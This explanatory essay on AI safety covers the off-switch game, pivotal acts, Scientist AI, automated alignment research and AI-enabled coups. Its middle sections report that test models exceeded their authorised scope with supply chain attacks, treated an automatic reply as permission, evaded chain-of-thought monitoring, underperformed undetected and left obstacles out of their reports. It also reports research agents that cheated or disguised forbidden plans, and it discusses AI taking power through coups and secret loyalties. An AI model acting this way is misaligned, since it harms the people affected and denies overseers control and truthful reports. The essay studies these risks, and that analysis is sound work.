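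The game assumes that the robot's own goal is to serve the human's interests. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that wants to calculate pi, which has no use for a human's opinion of the action. The game mostly covers cases where the developers have got the goal roughly right, but corrigibility matters most when they have got it wrong.

Other assumptions concern the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that for any pattern of beliefs and human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. It calls the original paper's assumptions about these patterns typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the robot's proposal as a message to a human with limited rationality, and considers the case where sending a message lowers the payoff. If asking lowered the payoff by 5 in the example, deferring to the fallible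 human would be worth −0.4, so the robot would switch itself off without asking.

The simple version also leaves out the robot's influence on the human. A robot that can describe its proposal in a flattering way might change the human's answer, and the robot then learns less from that answer about what the human wants. The game also ignores timing. Switching off is worth 0 however late it happens, but a real agent may be halfway through something dangerous. *The Law of Stop* points out that regulators can deal with this by setting the conditions in which a system operates, as they do with speed limits, distances between vehicles and brake standards, so that a stop is still adequate when somebody orders it.

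### Could people check a plan for a pivotal act?

Deferring to a human only helps if the human can tell good actions from bad ones, which is doubtful for the plans that matter most. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't do this for a pivotal act. A useful AI would have to find strategies that people can't find themselves, and the results would depend on a world that people only partly understand. People therefore couldn't tell from the AI's output whether the consequences would be good. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check beforehand.

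Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that experience in nearly every field of research and development shows that checking a result is far easier than producing it. He applies this to alignment research, where an AI might propose ideas that people could evaluate even if they would have taken years to think of them.

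Checking a proposal is much easier than producing it in some cases, but not in others. A proof may take a mathematician years to find and a machine a second to check. A beginner can't tell whether a chess program's quiet pawn move is good, but can check that a forced checkmate in three works by trying every reply. Someone who reads a new protein's sequence, however, may have no idea what it will do in a living body. They could test it in a laboratory first. People can test parts of a pivotal act in the same way, but nobody can rehearse the whole event, and a problem that appears only at full scale would appear too late.

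Whether review prevents disasters seems to depend more on the AI's intentions than on the difficulty of the subject. Christiano's evidence comes mostly from fields where the people who propose ideas aren't trying to get a disaster past the reviewers. Suppose 1% of an honest AI's plans contain a disastrous mistake, and reviewers catch 95% of these while approving every sound plan. About one approved plan in 2,000 would be disastrous. If the AI is instead looking for disastrous plans that reviewers will approve, the 95% catch rate hardly matters, because the AI can search for plans among the 5% that reviewers miss.

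Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible for a deceptive AI that understands its reviewers well, but he makes it about every possible pivotal output, and that broader claim is much harder to establish. Christiano's reply is more convincing for an AI that makes honest mistakes, or one whose reviewers have help from other trustworthy AI systems. It is a good reason to want an AI whose reasoning people can read, since they could then look for bad intentions as well as bad plans.

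### How often do agents exceed their authority?

The clearest recent evidence about authorisation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security test, had attacked software outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed a supply chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* notes that GPT-5.5 was run on fewer tests.

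These figures don't show how often Astra does this in ordinary use. AISI tested the model before its release, in a simulation with no access to real systems, and switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour. AISI considers the simulation the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs that it was in one. It might have been more reckless because it thought nobody could get hurt, or more careful because it thought somebody was watching.

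The instructions also affected the rate, which fell substantially when AISI told Astra that everything not on a list was out of scope. Some of the original attacks may therefore have come from a loose reading of the task. But a loose reading can't explain all of them, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack under the stricter wording, and Financial Express reports that the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway.

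Astra often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In the off-switch game, asking is useful because the agent learns from the answer what the human wants. An agent can't learn this from an automatic reply, so one that cared about the answer should have been just as uncertain afterwards. Asking can still be a good sign, because a person who reads the request has the chance to refuse.

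OpenAI's own results are much more favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, or roughly one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket adds that these findings don't establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment.

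The two sets of results are compatible because they come from very different situations. Most coding tasks offer little reason to break rules, while AISI gave the model a hacking task and an opportunity to overstep. An agent could behave better on average and still behave worse when it has a strong reason to break rules. Those situations matter more for a pivotal event, since an agent might need only one good opportunity.

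Some evidence comes from outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation with open internet access in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI had again deliberately made the test permissive, with some safety filters turned off.

### Can overseers still read the reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that its misbehaviour shows up in what the monitors can see.

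OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Financial Express reports that in one set of tests, Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it.

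OpenAI's main caveat is that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Inc. Russia's report on a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra adds that the ability to alter a chain of thought doesn't prove an intention to deceive. In some tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping detection. The decline therefore doesn't show that Astra has bad intentions, but it makes them harder to rule out, even when Astra behaves well in OpenAI's other tests.

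Some of the causes have nothing to do with deception. The same study found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down every step, and that model design, training methods and efforts to save computing also contribute. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, so companies that process millions of requests have a reason to choose the larger one.

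Competition could make AI agents' reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by a design called a looped Transformer, which OpenAI used in Astra. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without a standard, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would be at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't.

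### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. As Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

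Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the same model completed complex tasks more reliably and had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. This resembles Thornley's point that useful qualities can make shutdown harder, although his theorems concern the shutdown button, not permissions in general. An agent that tries to overcome every obstacle needs some way to distinguish a missing permission from a bug.

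The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release because of an outcome property. The tests caught the problem, and OpenAI could withhold the model because it was still under the company's control. A model that hid its behaviour better might have passed the tests.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Zvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That may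 be too pessimistic about the scores, but a model that can recognise a test and leaves things out of its reports gives its overseers less evidence for deciding whether to correct it.

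## Agents limited to a single task

Developers who can't guarantee that an AI has good goals, or that it will let people correct it, might still be able to make it safe enough for one job. The difficulty is finding a job that matters enough. On Arbital, the central question about limited AI is whether there is a pivotal act such that an AI that does it, but not certain other things, is much safer to build.

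Designing a single-task agent for this purpose is hard only because the agent must be both safe and able to do something important. Arbital's example of an absolutely safe "AI" is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which will never harm anyone but will not save the world either.

Yudkowsky's two-part test for alternatives to aligned AI also applies to limited AI. A proposal must be easier or safer than the easiest pivotal version of alignment, and it must open a clear path to victory. The first condition is hard to meet because the easiest version may be quite modest. Arbital suggests that a "Task AGI", which carries out particular jobs for its operators, could stop later AI projects from destroying the world even if it were only narrowly aligned with human values. A new proposal has to be easier or safer than that, not just easier or safer than an AI that people would trust to run the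 future.

Proposals that are safe tend not to be able to do anything important, and vice versa. The proof-only oracle was safe but had no important use. As Arbital points out, an AI that can do something important usually has to act in the real world, which brings back all the usual safety problems.

In one of Arbital's candidate pivotal events, a limited AI might prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with only acceptable collateral damage. To judge which damage is acceptable, the AI would have to know whether people would rather lose a data centre, a national power grid or a year of internet access. A task that sounds purely technical therefore requires it to understand what people value.

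### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's most detailed candidate avoids some of this by leaving the hardest questions to people. It uses a "behaviorist genie", an AI that carries out orders but can't model human minds in much detail. The AI can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology. It can also understand an order to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible, and it can work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators use the device to upload fifty researchers, who then think 10,000 times faster than everyone else.

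At that speed, one day in the outside world gives each researcher about 27 years to think, and a week gives about 190 years. If a rival company were six months from finishing a dangerous AI, the researchers would have roughly 5,000 years each.

As with any behaviorist AI, the AI's crude model of people is meant to keep it from manipulating them or harming simulated minds. The AI also wouldn't need to know what a good future looks like, because the researchers would work that out.

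Arbital counts the uploading as pivotal because the best strategy would be drastically different afterwards. The fifty researchers, who would otherwise be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, would have almost unlimited time to check their work. They would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail, so the uploading wouldn't save the world by itself.

The plan could fail for several reasons. One is that the speedup applies only to thinking, so the researchers would experience a week of computing on outside hardware as a 190-year wait. This hardly matters if alignment mostly requires theory, but it removes most of the advantage if alignment requires training large models and observing what they do.

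The simulations might also be subtly wrong. An AI that can't model minds in detail may not know which errors matter. A small fault in how the simulated brains form memories could go unnoticed on the first day and leave fifty people insane by the end of the week. The operators could reduce this risk by pausing the simulation after an hour to interview the researchers, who would by then have lived through more than a year.

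The scans create another danger. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a brain scan detailed enough to reveal the brain's algorithms, which quickly leads to brain-like AI without human values. The same device could therefore help people solve alignment or help somebody else build AI without solving it. It would also produce the kind of information that the designers wanted to keep from the AI.

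A more basic problem is that restricting the AI's knowledge of minds doesn't limit its physical capabilities. An AI that can build the scanner can presumably build weapons. The order to minimise simulation error is also open-ended. An AI that took it literally might convert more and more of the world into computers to remove the last errors, like Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. The operators would need an AI that settles for a good enough result and stops when told to.

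They would also need to trust the fifty researchers, who could outthink everyone else on Earth. Arbital has an entry on the "moral hazard" that a powerful AI's owners might use it to make themselves "God-Emperor", and people running at 10,000 times normal speed would face a similar temptation.

The upload AI is probably safer than an AI with a general instruction to improve the world. But it would still have to be corrigible, interpret its order sensibly and use an extremely dangerous technology correctly the first time, so it may not be *much* safer.

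### Is there a weak pivotal act?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no AI can be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to perform a pivotal act. He calls a system "passively safe" if it is harmless merely because it is weak, as a sponge is. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. About two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, several others will be able to as well.
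2. One of them will do it unless something stops them, and building a harmless system doesn't stop anybody.
3. The first developers therefore have to use their AI for an act that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one.
4. People can't perform such an act now, because those they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. The AI must be able to do things that people couldn't have worked out for themselves.
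5. Abilities generalise. Nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, and an AI with the abilities for a pivotal act will be able to do many other things.
6. So an AI that can perform a pivotal act can also kill everyone. It is safe only if its makers have successfully designed it not to, just as a nuclear reactor depends on working safety features to avoid a meltdown.

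His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and says the AI would need slightly less power than the example suggests. He says developers couldn't train an AI by letting it fail at the task a thousand times, since people would notice. It would have to learn its skills and good behaviour in safer conditions, then apply them in very different ones.

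The first two premises assume that developers can't coordinate. Yudkowsky says that restraint by the most powerful developers would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. A long delay could be enough, though, for people who had a plan for using it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe global coordination as the only way out of the race between companies and countries. They hope that governments will find it easier to agree on rules if safer kinds of AI can provide most of the benefits. If governments enforced such rules, no AI would have to stop anyone. A fairly weak AI might help inspectors check compliance, but the pivotal event would then be the agreement, and the AI would be only one contributor to it.

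The fourth premise doesn't distinguish between being cleverer and being faster. The fifty uploads are no cleverer than the researchers they came from, yet creating them would be pivotal because they could do much more in the time available. An AI that did competent, ordinary research in enormous quantities might similarly achieve something that people couldn't, even if a person could follow every step. Yudkowsky could reply that rivals would soon have the same AI, and that a large amount of good research doesn't prevent anybody from building a dangerous system.

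The fifth premise is convincing for cars of different colours but less so for tasks that differ more. A chess program can't drive. Bengio and colleagues point to protein-structure prediction as major scientific progress that didn't require an agent. The protein-design engine could go beyond this and lead to nanotechnology without being able to deceive people. But its users would then have to find a way to use nanotechnology to stop every dangerous AI project in the world, which probably requires much broader abilities.

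Even if every premise is true, it follows only that weakness can't make a pivotal AI safe. A strong AI restricted to one job, such as the upload AI, could still be easier to make safe than an unrestricted one. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that completed a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Restrictions that made this even somewhat easier would be worth having.

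His evidence that no weak pivotal act exists is mainly that nobody has named one, along with the general point that preventing all other AGI takes a lot of power. These are good reasons to be suspicious of proposals that sound easy, but they don't prove that no weak pivotal act exists.

### A scientist that doesn't want anything

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and his colleagues have proposed a different kind of limit. They want to build a system, called "Scientist AI", that can answer questions about anything but has no goals.

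The proposal depends on an account of what makes an agent dangerous. Bengio and colleagues identify three "pillars" of agency, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, and so its ability to change the world.
- **Goal-directedness** is the tendency to prefer one outcome to another and act accordingly.

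Some researchers claim that an AI needs broad intelligence, goals and the ability to act to cause the disasters they fear, so removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A person with complete locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and want many things, but can't act on any of them. A self-driving car acts and has a goal, but it knows too little about anything except driving to take over the world. These researchers also claim that a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goal of its own, although developers usually give it goals when they train it to please users.

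This is a plausible account of how people might lose control, but it doesn't cover misuse. The protein-design engine could end civilisation without having any goals if the wrong person used it. Affordances are hard to remove from a useful system, because anyone who acts on its answers gives it some influence over the world. The proposal therefore concentrates on eliminating goals, with tight limits on affordances as a second protection.

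Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The weight of a theory *T* depends on how well it predicts the data *D* and on how short it is:

P(*T*|*D*) ∝ P(*D*|*T*) × 2^(−*L*)

*L* is the theory's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight before the data are taken into account. The system then averages over the theories to find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*:

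P(*Y*|*X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y*|*X*, *T*) × P(*T*|*D*)

Averaging the predictions of competing theories makes Scientist AI cautious. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to install a software patch. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but one implies a 0.1% chance that the patch will cause serious harm and the other implies a 30% chance. A system that settled on the first theory would approve the patch. Scientist AI would report a risk of about 15%, and a guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 1% would stop the agent.

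### Keeping goals out

Simply asking a system to predict things doesn't guarantee that it will have no goals, so the design has several further protections.

Scientist AI is trained to treat statements in its data as things people said. If a company says that its product is safe, the system learns only that the company said so. Similarly, it treats a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about what people write, not as an example to copy. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation Bengio set up to develop the idea, argues that the system will therefore never learn to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour in human writing.

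Another property is what LawZero calls "consequence invariance". Training rewards the system for accurate probabilities on a fixed set of data, and never for anything that happens after someone uses a prediction. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan over time.

Accurate predictions can influence events. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank is sound, they may leave their money there. Both predictions would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should make, and a hidden preference could determine which one it does make. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no effect, because a question like "Will the bank fail if nobody sees this prediction?" has only one correct probability.

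They also expect the preference for short theories to work against hidden agendas. A theory that included secret instructions for an agent would be longer, and 10 extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely before any evidence is considered. If those instructions also made its predictions worse, the evidence would make it even less likely.

The number overstates how secure this last protection is. A harmful agenda might have a short description, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the threat needs more research. A real system would also only approximate these calculations. According to their paper, researchers had so far used the relevant methods only on short theories about particular subjects, with neural networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems.

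*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to fill part of this gap by proving that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get harmful actions past a guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper assumes that such predictors are rare to begin with, and training doesn't directly reward the pattern. The rarity assumption needs the most scrutiny, because the proof provides little assurance if some simple flaw could make a predictor understate many risks at once.

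### Turning the scientist into an agent

Even a perfect Scientist AI would be dangerous in some people's hands. A user could ask what a person trying to make a billion dollars would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop. The system would still have no goal of its own, but the loop would supply one, along with memory and the ability to act.

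Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI should check each question and answer and block those that are too likely to cause harm. But someone who stole the system could run it without the second copy. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

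Bengio has since presented this possibility as an advantage, telling 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees. This would make the proposal much more useful to companies that want to sell agents, but its safety could no longer depend on the absence of goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the proposal does not adequately address the consequences of success. The criticism has some merit, because an honest and extremely knowledgeable predictor would be valuable to anyone who wanted to build a dangerous agent.

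Scientist AI does better on the first half of the double test than on the second. Bengio and colleagues suggest three uses for it, including speeding up ordinary science and acting as a guardrail for other AI systems. Faster science could help cure cancer, but that wouldn't be a pivotal event. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was guarding, and it wouldn't constrain developers who chose not to use it.

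The third use is to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. This use is more plausibly pivotal. An untrustworthy agent helping with the research might put a flaw in the design that people couldn't detect, whereas an honest predictor would have no reason to. Bengio and colleagues add that the world might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one. In that case, Scientist AI would help people build the agent that performs the pivotal act, but they would still need that agent.

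### Can AI agents do the alignment research?

AI companies are already trying to use ordinary agents for alignment research. The most detailed test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems to fix in other models, including deception, power-seeking, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

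For each problem, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents read each other's results before trying again. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

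The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test would close 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, so a method scores zero on a problem if it fails to improve even one of its tests.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. For each problem, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

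Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the humans. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five could work for 48 hours for $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned for eight hours.

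Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The human researchers never saw how well their ideas worked, so they couldn't improve them, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. The best of 150 noisy results will usually look better than it is. The fixes may also have made the model worse at following instructions. All ten reported methods lowered its score on a test of this ability, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The study's check for lost abilities would have detected only a larger or more clear-cut drop.

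Another experiment came closer to what alignment would require in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

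### Would that be pivotal?

These agents resemble the fifty uploads in that they could supply an enormous amount of cheap, fast research while people chose the problems. But Opus 4.8 is a general model that can write code, search the internet and reason about people. The experiment limited its task and permissions but not its capabilities, so its safety depends on whether it stays within those limits or its overseers notice when it doesn't.

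The agents mostly followed the rules. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best. However, the reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. Other research from Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did, which is a concern for a method that relies on teams.

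The agents also need a score that they can try to improve. A public test provides one for deception, but there is no safe way to measure whether a model would seize power if it were certain of success. Chen and colleagues recognise that their results may not apply to problems like this, where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. These problems matter most for an agent that could cause a pivotal event.

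AI agents differ from the uploads most in whose work they speed up. Uploading would make fifty alignment researchers 10,000 times faster and leave everyone else as they were. AI agents can also speed up the work of making AI more powerful, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment needs ten more years of research and a dangerous AI is five years away. If agents double the speed of both, alignment will take five years and the dangerous AI will arrive in two and a half. For alignment to be finished first in this example, agents would have to speed it up more than twice as much as capabilities research.

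A company could make automated alignment research pivotal by assigning most of its agents to alignment and slowing its other research, provided its competitors didn't overtake it. The same model can do either kind of work, so the outcome depends partly on how the company chooses to use its agents.

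## Whether the agent's own properties decide the outcome

Some critics doubt that an agent's properties determine how a pivotal event turns out, because a company's choices about how to use its AI agents may matter more than anything about the agents. Others think that safety depends mainly on an AI's surroundings, that no single agent will be responsible for the outcome, or that "good" and "bad" are too crude to describe the outcome.

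### Obedient to whom?

An obedient agent gets its aims from whoever directs it, so two copies of the same model could have opposite effects if a public health agency directs one and a would-be dictator directs the other. Corrigibility wouldn't prevent the harm, because the dictator's copy would stop only when he told it to.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger for AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. If AI systems could do all their work, a leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation. A very small group, or even one person, could then overthrow an established democracy.

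Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The first is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A head of state might, for example, insist that the army's robots follow their commander-in-chief. The second is AI with a secret loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass this loyalty on to the next, and an army could eventually buy robots that run on one of these systems. The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release models that are extremely good at hacking or designing weapons.

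The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and suggests protections against each.

| Route | How it would work | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient military AI | A leader orders robots that answer only to him to seize the government | Train military AI to follow the law, and split control so that nobody commands enough of it for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Someone outside the chain of command uses a loyalty hidden in the army's systems | Use AI from several independent developers, and audit models for hidden aims |
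| Hacking | Someone with far better hacking AI disables some military systems and takes over others | Use the best hacking AI to secure critical systems before releasing it widely |
| Secret build-up | A company's automated factories produce an army of drones | Require government oversight of AI weapons development |

None of these routes requires control of the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening.

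A coup in one country isn't normally a pivotal event, but it could be if that country led the world in AI. Davidson and colleagues think its new ruler might be able to take control of other countries too, and then use AI to preserve his goals indefinitely.

### When people do the planning

Carlsmith's APS systems make plans and understand power, but a catastrophe may not require an AI that does either. Someone who wants to rule the world could use a system that is superb at hacking, persuasion and running factories but never pursues an aim of its own. He could divide the job into steps, decide when to hide and when to attack, and give the system one step at a time. If he succeeded, everyone else would lose control of the future as permanently as if the system had thought of the plan itself.

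The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a small-scale example of a destructive tool that relied on human planning. The worm was sophisticated, but people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years preparing the attack. If AI gains dangerous skills before it becomes good at long-term planning, people could misuse it in this way well before anyone builds an APS system.

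A person who does the planning for AI systems can direct only so many of them, and he has to sleep. He may also leave evidence that investigators know how to look for, such as messages, purchases and accomplices. He could avoid some of these limits by letting the systems plan for him, but he would then be relying on their goals.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that using AI to stage a coup would be dangerous for the plotter. He has to trust the AI to seize power for him, and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. A misaligned AI could therefore help him take over and then keep power for itself. Davidson and colleagues likewise think that a coup might succeed only until the AI systems behind it seized power themselves.

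### Obedient AI in many hands

A coup relies on one group having much better AI than everyone else. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers the opposite situation, in which many people control AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. Any of them could tell an AI to hide, build factories and become more intelligent until it could defeat the others. The post argues that the first to attack will probably win and is likely to be one of the worst people, since decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction.

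One commenter thinks this contradicts the post's claim that a pivotal act would be difficult. An attacker who can permanently stop everyone else from building a rival AI can perform a pivotal act, so somebody with better intentions could use the same method. The post's author replies that the method might work but be extremely bloody, in which case the person with better intentions would be slower to use it. This reply is fair, but the argument still depends on the assumption that attacking will be easier than defending. The post's main support for this assumption is that explosions are harder to stop than to cause by surprise.

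The number of people in control matters a great deal if the assumption is correct. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack. With nine people, the same as the number of countries with nuclear weapons, the chance of a decade without an attack is about 91%. With 1,000 people, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

But if each AI refuses 99% of these orders, the chance of a decade without an attack is about 90%, even with 1,000 people in control. This assumes that people give up after one refusal, whereas a determined owner could rephrase the order or retrain the AI. Even so, the example shows that an AI's own properties still matter when people control it, because the worst owner's intentions have much less effect if the AI won't carry them out.

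Most of the protections against coups depend on such properties. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI. These rules are hard to write because a president and a court may disagree about what the law is during a constitutional crisis. An AI that refuses too many orders will also be less useful, which gives a leader an excuse to remove the rules.

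An AI's objection to coups also conflicts with corrigibility, because an AI that always lets its principals correct it will let them remove the objection. An AI that resists this change is safer against a dictator but more dangerous if its understanding of the law is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to require several independent people to approve such a change, so that the AI remains correctable but no single person can change it for his own purposes.

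The people in charge of an AI may therefore decide the outcome, but they do so partly by choosing its properties, often years before anyone gives the crucial order. Besides asking whether an AI is obedient, its developers have to decide whom it should obey and what it should refuse to do for those people.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether an AI model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it.

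Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may say only that a project is due tomorrow and that the details are on a web page. The harm is in the web page, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary biology. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

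"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites block phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. An AI company can also review everything an account has asked for over several weeks, which reveals much more about the user's intentions than any single request.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety covers matters that go beyond a particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

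Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that developers should sometimes change the model and sometimes the system around it, and that blanket statements against either aren't helpful. The disagreement between the two essays is smaller than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce some things in any context, such as sexual images of children.

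This argument is strong for a model that only answers questions, but weaker for an agent. An agent that runs an entire phishing campaign has to write the email, build the web page and collect the stolen passwords, so it has information that a model asked only to write the email lacks. A criminal could hide the purpose by giving each part to a different agent, but would then have to do more of the planning.

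An advanced agent can also change its setting. An AI that is good at hacking might be able to turn off the monitoring that made it safe, whereas a self-driving car can't redesign the roads. The setting then protects people only if the agent can't or won't alter it.

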